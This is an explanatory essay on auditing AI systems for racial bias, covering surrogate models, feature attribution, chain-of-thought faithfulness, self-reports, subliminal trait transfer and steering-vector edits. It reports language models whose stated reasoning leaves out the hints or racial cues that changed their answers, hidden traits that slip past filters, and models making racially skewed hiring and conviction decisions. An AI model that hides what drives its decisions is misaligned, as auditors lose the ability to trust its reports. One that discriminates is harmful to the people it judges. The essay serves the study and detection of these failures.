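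A single difference of this kind would have to be very large to explain the results. Suppose 60 per cent of Black patients and 40 per cent of white patients had their X-rays taken on a portable machine. A network that recognised only the type of machine would have an AUC of 0.6. For it to reach 0.98, the two percentages would have to differ by 96 points. But many small differences could add up, just as several weak proxies can together identify a loan applicant's race.

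The signal behind the AUC of 0.98 could come from patients' bodies or from hospital procedures, and a hospital can't determine which from that figure alone. The source would matter for the remedy, because a hospital could standardise its exposures and positions but not its patients' bodies.

### Recognising race and using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which shows that the images contain the information. But a network trained to find disease might not compute a patient's race. Even if it did encode race, meaning that someone could read it from the network's internal activity, the network might not use it to make a diagnosis.

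A model can encode race without using it. Suppose Model C computes the same estimate of race as Model A, r = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃, but its score is x₁ − 0·r. An engineer who looked inside would find the estimate, but changing it would not alter any decision. Model B uses race but doesn't encode it, since it penalises racial cues without combining them into an estimate.

It is also easy to misjudge what a network's activity shows. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, trained a network to predict which chess piece an expert would move, then trained other models to infer facts about the board from that network's activity. The simplest model was 77 per cent accurate at predicting whether White was ahead on pieces, but White was ahead on 76 per cent of the boards, so always answering "yes" would have done nearly as well. A more flexible model reached 81 per cent. Even perfect accuracy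 would not have shown that the network used this fact to choose a piece.

Jabbour and others predicted race from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients with an AUC of only 0.66 (uncertainty range 0.54 to 0.79), a result that Gichoya and colleagues discuss as conflicting with their own. Jabbour's team used networks that had first learned from other collections, then adjusted only the final layers to the new images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this procedure may have lowered the score. But if the earlier training was for a different purpose, the lower score could better indicate how much a diagnostic network encodes about race without being trained to.

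Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They base this on two findings, that networks can recognise race and that diagnostic models perform differently across races. The second finding comes from earlier studies, and their own work did not establish any new disparities. One of those studies, by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, examined underdiagnosis, where a model wrongly reports that a patient is healthy. According to Gichoya and colleagues, such diagnostic models would wrongly identify more Black and female patients as healthy than white and male patients.

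Together, the two findings give reason to suspect that the models use race, but they don't show that they do. Suppose a diagnostic network has no information about race and often misses faint signs of disease. If a hospital's Black patients are X-rayed earlier in their illness than its white patients, the network will miss more disease among the Black patients. Removing information about race could not reduce this gap, because the network has none.

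*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined newer models, trained on both images and text. On one of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used, it also found substantial diagnostic gaps between groups defined by sex, age or race. The rate of underdiagnosis differed by around 20 per cent between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, a gap by age rather than race. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, in which the model reports disease in healthy people. This could happen if the model were more likely to classify people in some groups as healthy, whether or not they are ill. The pattern doesn't show whether the model identified the group or responded to something else in the images.

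*Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the work by Gichoya and colleagues, warned that a model could use race to misclassify all Black patients without radiologists being able to tell from the images. A hospital that recorded patients' race and later confirmed their diagnoses could detect this, because the errors would be concentrated in one group. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend recording race where possible and checking each model's performance by race, sex and age. These checks would reveal the difference in error rates but not its cause.

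The bank's auditor could look for the cause by submitting the same application with a different name. A hospital's auditor can't run an equivalent test, because she would need two X-rays that differ only in the features the network recognises as race, and no one yet knows what those features are.

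## Explanations drawn from the outputs alone

An auditor who can't look inside a model may still want to explain in plain terms how it decides. She can fit an explanation to its outputs or, if it is a language model, prompt it to explain its decisions. Either approach can produce a statement such as "the name lowered this applicant's score by 6 points", which is easier to use than a table of decisions but may be false.

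### A readable copy of the model

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that someone trains to imitate another model's outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, use surrogates when the auditor has a file of past cases with their scores and outcomes but can't submit new cases. They train two readable models on the same file. The mimic model learns to predict the score that the original gave each person, and the outcome model learns to predict what happened, such as whether the person defaulted. Both have the form

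g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the prediction and g puts it on a suitable scale. Each hᵢ is a curve giving the amount that one feature adds or takes away, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's.

Suppose the mimic of the bank's model subtracts 10 points for Black applicants, while the outcome model subtracts 4 on the same scale. The bank then scores Black applicants lower than their repayment records support, given the other features in the file.

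Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a formula for estimating whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored stops, the mimic recovered these weights and gave the other features zero. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The mimic gave no weight to the eight features the police said they had left out, including race and sex.

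COMPAS was harder to copy. In ProPublica's file, the mimic rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcome model did. But its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. More flexible models did no better, and adding data on 3,000 more defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues concluded that the file probably lacked important inputs.

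They also devised a test for missing inputs. If the original model used a feature that is missing from the file and helps to predict outcomes, the mimic and the outcome model should both make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. But the test can't detect a missing feature that has no relation to outcomes. If the bank's model penalised Black names although names had nothing to do with repayment, the test could miss the penalty when the file didn't include names.

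### What the race term in a copy means

A non-zero race term doesn't show that the original model used race. Suppose the bank's score is x₁ − 0.2·x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the share of Black residents in the applicant's postcode. The auditor's file contains income and race but no postcodes. Among applicants with the same income, Black applicants live in postcodes that are on average 60 per cent Black, and white applicants in postcodes that are 10 per cent Black. The race term in her copy will be

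−0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.10

If she adds postcodes to the file, the race term becomes zero and the postcode term becomes −0.2. The bank's model is the same in both cases. The result without postcodes shows only that scores differ by race among people with the same income.

A race term of zero doesn't show that the model is unbiased either. Tan and colleagues include race in the copy even if the original never received it, and they suggest that a flat race term can indicate whether the original is racially biased as well as whether it used race. This fails in the second half of the example, where the file contains the proxy. The copy can then match the original without using race, however much the postcode penalty hurts Black applicants.

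Even a copy that matches a model's outputs perfectly can compute them differently. Model A in the earlier example estimated an applicant's race from postcode and name, then lowered the score in proportion to that estimate. An additive model of the kind Tan and colleagues use would reproduce Model A's scores exactly, with one term for postcode and one for name. That copy is Model B, which does not estimate race.

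### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a single output among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, relies on Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing a team's winnings among its members. Calculating them involves revealing an applicant's features one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of revealing the features.

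The result depends on how one fills in the features that are still hidden. Suppose the bank's model takes 40 points off applicants who live in a mostly Black postcode and ignores names. Half the applicants have Black names, and 80 per cent of them live in such a postcode, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The table gives the expected change in score for an applicant with a Black name and a mostly Black postcode.

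| What one has revealed | Postcode drawn from all applicants | Postcode drawn from applicants with the same name type |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | −20 |
| Name only | −20 | −32 |
| Postcode only | −40 | −40 |
| Both | −40 | −40 |

In the first version, revealing the name never changes the expected score, so the name gets 0 and the postcode gets −20. In the second, revealing the name lowers the expected score by 12 points if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so the name gets the average, −6, and the postcode gets −14. An auditor who used the second version could report that the name lowered the applicant's score by 6 points, although changing the name would never change the score.

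The second version answers a reasonable question, how much we can learn about the score from the name, but the result is misleading when someone takes it as the name's effect on the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this version gave large credit to completely irrelevant features.

Their own theorem concerns methods that have two properties. A method is complete if the attributions for an example x add up to the difference between its score and the average score over some comparison group:

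Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The first version of SHAP is complete and linear, as is Integrated Gradients, which normally requires access to the model's internals. The second version of SHAP is complete but not linear, because it gave the name an attribution of −6 even though the model ignores names, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

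Suppose an auditor wants to use an attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be her lowest chance of being right about any model that does respond, and specificity her lowest chance of being right about any model that doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin toss.

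For example, suppose a model's only input is the Black share of an applicant's postcode, and one applicant lives in a postcode that is 80 per cent Black. One model gives everyone a score of 60. Another gives this applicant 60 and averages 60 over all applicants, but its score falls from 70 to 50 as the Black share rises from 75 to 85 per cent. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, which is 60 − 60 = 0 for both models. In general, one can keep a model's behaviour fixed for people with inputs similar to the applicant's and still produce any attribution by changing how the model treats people with very different inputs.

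The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around the example, with part of the comparison group outside the neighbourhood the auditor cares about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable. The theorem doesn't cover a name cue that is only ever 0 or 1, because it can't vary over a range.

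A worst-case result may not apply to the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if a model's score would rise or fall with a feature, and if the score was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that examine only the area around an example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

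They recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to detect a 1 per cent change in output when a feature moves by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five random queries give her a 92 per cent chance of detecting it for a single feature, but she needs about 20,000 for ten features that may act together. If the feature is a name with two possible values, she needs two queries, plus any repeats to measure noise. An attribution is therefore a poor substitute for a paired test when she can run one.

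### The effect of a concept in a text

In a personal statement, an applicant's race might be apparent from a surname, a college and a remark about a church. Crediting each word separately wouldn't give the effect of race. Researchers instead try to estimate the effect of the whole concept by comparing texts in which it differs. If C is the concept and "do" means that someone sets its value, the average effect is

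E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

A model may often predict a label when a feature is present even if the feature doesn't cause the prediction. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that uses this pattern only as a first screen. A paired test must then confirm that the feature is a cause, by comparing the model's predictions on the original texts with its predictions on copies edited to remove the feature.

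It is hard to know what the edited text should look like, because if an applicant's race had been different, her schooling might have been too. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, had people rewrite restaurant reviews. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generated texts with GPT-4o. For each of three tasks, they invented a world and drew a diagram of how traits such as race, education and experience affect one another in it. GPT-4o then wrote a text from a set of traits, a template and some personal details. To make the comparison text, they changed one trait, updated every trait it influences, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and details.

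This gives a reference for scoring methods that must estimate the effect without such pairs. The table shows averages over three tasks and five models. Guessing would give an ordering score of about 0.5.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct ordering of effects (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Find the most similar existing text with the other trait, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

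Editing had done better than matching on CEBaB, where human edits were the standard. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well, but that such edits don't follow the causes in the invented world. This matters to anyone who has a language model rewrite applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their automated search. It doesn't show that the edits in that search were wrong, because Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, while Toker and colleagues wanted the consequences to change as well.

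In the test, work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's assessments of CVs. The top three from matching included age instead of race, and the top three from editing included socioeconomic status instead of race. An auditor who relied on either list would have missed race.

Toker and colleagues also report that some language models are largely insensitive to demographic traits, probably because of their later training. The results for race are more mixed. When GPT-4o assessed CVs, changing race moved its predictions by 0.42 on their scale, compared with 0.64 for the labels in the invented world. When it predicted whether a nurse would experience violence at work, race moved its predictions by 0.72 and the invented labels by 0.48, and GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models. The scale adds up changes regardless of direction, so differences in wording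 between the two texts could also account for some of this.

### Asking for reasons

With a language model, the auditor can read the chain of thought or ask the model why it refused someone. Miles Turpin and others introduced the usual test of such explanations in 2023. They added a cue to a question, such as a supposed expert's opinion, that pointed to a particular answer. The models often followed the cue and gave reasons that never mentioned it. A racial cue can also change a model's answer without appearing in its reasons, as in Claude Sonnet 4's two decisions on the janitor's loan.

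Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. They asked each question with and without a cue and kept the cases where the cue changed the answer. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought gave the cue as the reason for the change. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 gave it as the reason in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. When the cue was a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's rate was near zero.

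Training may explain part of the difference. Developers of ordinary models often reward responses that people like, and an admission that the model followed a professor's opinion against its own reasoning may look worse than a confident argument. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score both kinds of response, it strongly preferred those that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the developers' reward systems.

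In a larger test, reported in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) found higher disclosure rates. The test gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, disclosure ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young counted disclosure.

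| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

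The gap for the professor is probably large because the keyword method counted any mention of him, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. The same ambiguity would affect an audit for race. A chain of thought that describes an applicant's background as irrelevant would count under the keyword method's standard but not under Claude's.

An earlier study by Chen and others found much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8 per cent for R1. The choice of standard may also help to explain this difference, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies.

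Many users never see the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the chain of thought about 87.5 per cent of the time but in the final answer only 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a final answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that stores only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

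How much should an auditor infer from silence? Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the name affected a particular refusal, and that the model never mentions a name that had no effect. If it discloses 40 per cent of real influences, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the name lowers the probability only to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

If it discloses 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 9 per cent. These rates are close to the lowest and highest that Young found, but he measured them on hints that stated an answer outright. A name is a subtler cue, and developers have reasons to train models not to cite race, so the disclosure rate for names could be much lower.

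A model's admission that an applicant's name counted against her is stronger evidence of bias than an explanation that doesn't mention the name, but the model might have refused her under any name. An auditor can check by changing the name. The explanation is then useful mainly for identifying which cue to test.

### Models that describe what they have learned

A chain of thought concerns one decision, but the auditor could also ask a general question, such as how heavily the model weighs an applicant's neighbourhood. In 2025 Jan Betley and others found that fine-tuned models could sometimes answer questions like this about themselves. For instance, models trained on examples of risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although none of the examples described them that way. A model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms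 of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report numbers as well as general tendencies. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice, such as between two flats or two loans. Every option had five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher value of

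Σ wᵢ × (value of attribute i)

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01). The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from what most people like. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

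This training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not implanted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could account for some of this accuracy, because a model's existing preferences probably resemble those of most people.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Fine-tuning on the choices might instead have made the models give matching reports. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides some evidence for a kind of self-knowledge, since its models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. But an auditor who can query a model gains little from asking it to predict its answers, since she can just collect the answers.

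The title of the paper by Plunkett and colleagues refers to "internal processes", which is more than the experiment measured. The experiment checked the models' reports against a regression on their choices, which is itself a surrogate fitted to outputs. If Models A and B could describe their own decisions, both could correctly report that a Black name lowers the output by 0.2, but their reports would not show which of them estimates race.

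A model's accuracy in describing its preferences about flats is also weak evidence that it would describe its racial bias accurately. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights could produce accurate self-description, but that the ability was specific to a domain and didn't always appear. Developers also have no reason to train models to deny a preference for high ceilings, but they do train them to avoid racist statements. GPT-4 produced favourable adjectives for African Americans but unfavourable ones for speakers of African American English, which suggests that a model's statements about race can differ greatly from its responses to a racial cue.

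If the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, an auditor could test whether it reports its own biases accurately. She could train many copies, each to give Black names a different random weight in its decisions, then ask each copy what weight it gives them and compare its answer with its decisions. If the copies' answers were accurate, a statement by the original model that it penalises Black names would be some evidence that it does. A denial would be weaker evidence, because the original may have been trained to answer such questions in a particular way, and fine-tuning the copies may not have overcome that training.

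### Traits that pass through unrelated text

So far the auditor has looked for evidence that a person can read. A model's outputs can also carry information that readers miss, as experiments on subliminal learning show. Cloud and others first reported the effect, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student becomes more likely to favour owls when asked about its preferences.

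The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although traits can also pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. The student may also acquire related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), these became more likely too, sometimes by more than the teacher's own trait did.

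Information about a teacher model's preference seems to be concentrated in a few small choices. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probability of each token, or piece of text, under biased and neutral instructions. In sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, the five most informative tokens accounted for about 67 per cent of the total difference.

Other methods can sometimes find the trait when people and language models miss it. In a variant called phantom transfer, researchers have the teacher write ordinary text, and then the researchers delete every mention of the trait. Pattern searches and language-model checks failed to filter out what remained, even when the researchers specified what to look for. However, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that fairly simple numerical summaries of the words could identify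 the topic of the hidden bias.

An experiment with owls weakens the argument that a model must be free of a bias because nobody can see a trace of it in thousands of its answers, though it doesn't show that a racial penalty would pass from one model to another in the same way. If a bank trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, it should therefore test the small model's decisions as well as check those outputs for racist content.

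Hidden information of this kind still can't distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. If Models A and B each scored the same million applicants, the two files of scores would be identical. If the bank then trained a student model on each file in the same way, the two students would also be identical.

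## What access to the model's internals adds

If the bank let its auditor look inside Models A and B, she could tell them apart at once, because only Model A estimates r before it calculates a score. A language model is much harder to read. It processes text in dozens of stages, called layers, and each layer turns every piece of the text into a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers. The auditor would have to find something in those numbers that corresponds to r, then check whether the model's decisions depend on it.

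### Finding a direction for race

Researchers usually look for a pattern across many of these numbers. Suppose the auditor runs the model on a set of applications with Black names, and then on the same applications with white names. Each time she records the activations h at one layer. She then subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean of h with Black names − mean of h with white names

The result is a direction in the model's internal activity. She can add some amount λ of it to the activations for any application,

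h′ = h + λd

and let the remaining layers work from h′ instead of h. A direction used in this way is a steering vector.

She can also remove the direction. Let u be d scaled to a length of 1. The product h · u measures how far an application's activations lie along the direction, and the edit sets this to the same value b for everyone:

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 3) for Black names and (1, −1) for white names. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 4.8 and −0.2 along this direction, and the auditor sets b to the midpoint, 2.3. An application with activations (3, 2) lies at 3.4, so the edit moves it back by 1.1, to (2.34, 1.12). After the edit, every application lies at 2.3, so the later layers can't use this direction to separate Black names from white ones.

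If the edit changes the model's decisions, those decisions depended on something along the direction. If the decisions stay the same, the model may encode race without using it, as Model C did.

The idea builds on TCAV, a method Been Kim and others published in 2018. TCAV measures the share of inputs for which a tiny step in a concept's direction raises the model's score (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, *Towards Procedural Fairness*, 2022).

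### Editing race out of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with an ordinary paired test. They gave language models real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

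In this simple setting, four open models had gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

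Details of the prompt interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's description and required a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when they also had to select only the top 10 per cent. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about welcoming people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but deleting those remarks left gaps of similar size.

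The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks closely examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

They also tested a cue that would remain in an anonymised résumé, a line saying that the candidate was active in a particular college's alumni tech network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and have broadly similar academic standing. The open models favoured candidates from the two Black colleges.

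Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models. They computed directions for race and sex from a separate set of invented, paragraph-long scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. They divided each number in the direction by how much it normally varied, then moved the activations to the midpoint at every layer and for every piece of text. The edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. It also worked for the colleges, even though the directions came from names.

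The edit lowered two of the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the share of candidates a model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

### Why the transfer is evidence about mechanism

An auditor with only outputs could have found that a model responds to both names and colleges. She couldn't have told whether it combines them into one quantity, like Model A, or handles each separately, like Model B. The edit can help with this. To a first approximation, the effect of a cue on a decision is

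effect = m × s + effect by other routes

where m is how far the cue moves the activations along the direction, and s is how much the decision changes for each unit of movement. Removing the direction eliminates only the first part. If a model treated colleges separately from names, a college would barely move the activations along a direction that came from names, so m would be close to zero and the edit would leave the college gap in place. Two directions chosen at random in a space of 5,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, and removing one would typically take away about a five-thousandth of an effect that ran along the other.

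The gap shrank after the edit, so the models' internal representations of names and colleges must have something in common, and the decisions must depend on it. In the tests of colleges and of selective hiring, the gaps had been as large as 7.6 points. If an edit reduces a gap of that size to below 2.5 points, at least two-thirds of the gap depended on what the edit removed. This evidence comes much closer to identifying a learned representation of race than a name test can, and it concerns what the models did with the résumés they were given.

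The success of the edit doesn't establish that the quantity shared by the names and colleges is race. Black and white names also differ in apparent status and familiarity, and a direction computed from them will include those differences. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus, and they cite the edit's success as their best evidence that race is responsible. But the same edit would have worked if the models associated both the Black names and the Black colleges with, say, a disadvantaged background.

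The edit might also have made the models less sensitive to small differences of any kind. The small change in acceptance rates is evidence against this, though an average can stay the same while individual decisions change in both directions. Editing random directions by the same amount and checking whether the racial gap remains would help test this.

An auditor also cannot expect the transfer to work in every model. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan, who erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. This reduced bias by about half, but the results carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

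### Steering a model towards a conviction

An auditor can also add a direction instead of removing it, and see how the model's decisions change. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) propose this in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* as a way to find bias that input tests miss. One of their tasks is the hypothetical trial, taken from Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study, in which the only evidence is something the defendant said.

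To find a race vector, they used pairs of texts in African American English and standard English. They gave more weight to texts that the model itself associated strongly with one race, and they subtracted the average activations for neutral texts. When they tested a sentence, they first removed whatever it already contributed along the direction, then added a chosen amount:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

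Here v is the race vector, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is the sentence's own position along v̂, measured from the neutral texts. The measure of bias is the slope of a straight line fitted to the conviction rates as λ varies from −1, the white end, to +1, the Black end.

The table compares the slopes with two input tests on the same task. In one test the defendant's dialect changes, and in the other the input states that the speaker is Black or white. Figures are in percentage points, and a positive figure means more convictions for Black defendants.

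| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The contrast was largest in Saul-7B, a model for legal texts. Changing the dialect produced a gap of 2.91 points, which the paper's text gives as around 2.5, while steering produced a gap of nearly 20. The two input tests gave conflicting results about who was worse off, much as different cues did in the 14.8 million prompts of Tonneau and colleagues. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that input tests are unreliable and that steering can expose a dependence on race that those tests miss.

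One objection to steering is that it puts a model into states that real inputs may never produce, so it may show what the model could do rather than what it does. Suppose the bank deletes every name and postcode before Model A sees an application, so that the estimate r is always zero. An engineer who forced r up to 1 would lower the score by 0.4, but no applicant's score would ever fall that way.

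In the equation for the effect of a cue, steering measures s, the response to movement along the direction. A dialect test measures the whole effect, which also depends on m, how far the dialect moves the activations. If dialect affected Saul-7B only through this direction, the two results would agree with m at about 0.15, since 0.15 × 19.66 is 2.9. The dialect test would then have measured the whole response to an ordinary sentence, whereas s is the response to a move of one full unit, half the distance between the two extremes.

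For the other three models, the steering results differ from those of both input tests, which found fewer convictions for Black defendants. Either the inputs moved the activations towards the white end of the direction, or they also affected the verdict in other ways that outweighed the direction's effect. The first explanation is possible for dialect, since Cyberey and colleagues found many sentences that a model associated with a different race from the one in the dataset. The second seems more likely when the prompt states the defendant's race, because developers train models to be careful about race when someone mentions it. An auditor could test these explanations by measuring where the activations from the real inputs lie along the direction.

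Cyberey and colleagues answer the objection, but with evidence about gender. In a credit-scoring task, stating that an applicant was a woman instead of a man lowered Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of bad credit by only 0.69 points, while steering gave a slope of −5.11. They then replaced the stated gender with first names. With names that almost always belong to one sex, the gap was 4.26 points, close to the steering result. It was only 0.54 points when they used all their names except those with 40 to 60 per cent female bearers. Steering had therefore pointed to a real effect that stronger cues could produce. For a finance model, steering also gave the correct direction of the effect, which the first input test had got wrong.

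They report no similar check for race, and the race result is less stable. The second vector in the table came from texts that people had written as themselves or as someone of another race. For three models, its slopes were similar to the first vector's, but for Saul-7B the slope fell from 19.66 to 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues attribute this to differences in the two vectors' layers and scales. If so, the figure of 20 points depends heavily on how one measures a unit, and comparing it with the 2.9 points from the dialect test means very little.

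Agreement between two vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both could include the same unwanted feature, such as informal writing. Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering gender affected other influences, and found that the importance of credit history, savings and other leading variables changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this was again a test of gender, and it used a task with clearly separate variables, which a defendant's single sentence doesn't have.

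A steep slope would give the bank's auditor good reason to look for applications with stronger racial cues than those she had tried. To learn whether the direction affects decisions about the bank's actual customers, she would do better to remove it from the model's activations as the model processes their applications, and count how many decisions change.

### Less race inside, more bias outside

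In the examples so far, a stronger response to an internal signal of race has meant more bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where a weaker response meant more bias. The paper compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

Researchers asked language models two kinds of question about the words "black" and "white". For explicit questions, the model said whether it agreed that black is related to, for example, a revolver. For implicit ones, it matched "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment cut biased answers to explicit questions from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent, but it raised the share of implicit answers that paired "black" with the negative word from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. Random pairing would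 give 50 per cent.

Sun and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations of the smaller 8-billion-parameter version. They copied those for "black" and "white" from the matching task into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. With activations from the aligned model, the answer shifted towards colour. With activations from the original model, it leaned very slightly towards race. When the matching task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's activations shifted the answer strongly towards race.

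They suggest that alignment taught the model to be careful only when it represents race, so it is not careful when it reads "black" as a colour. To test this, they recorded activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the matching task. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The insertion worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which the two words referred to race reduced biased pairings to 42.4 per cent.

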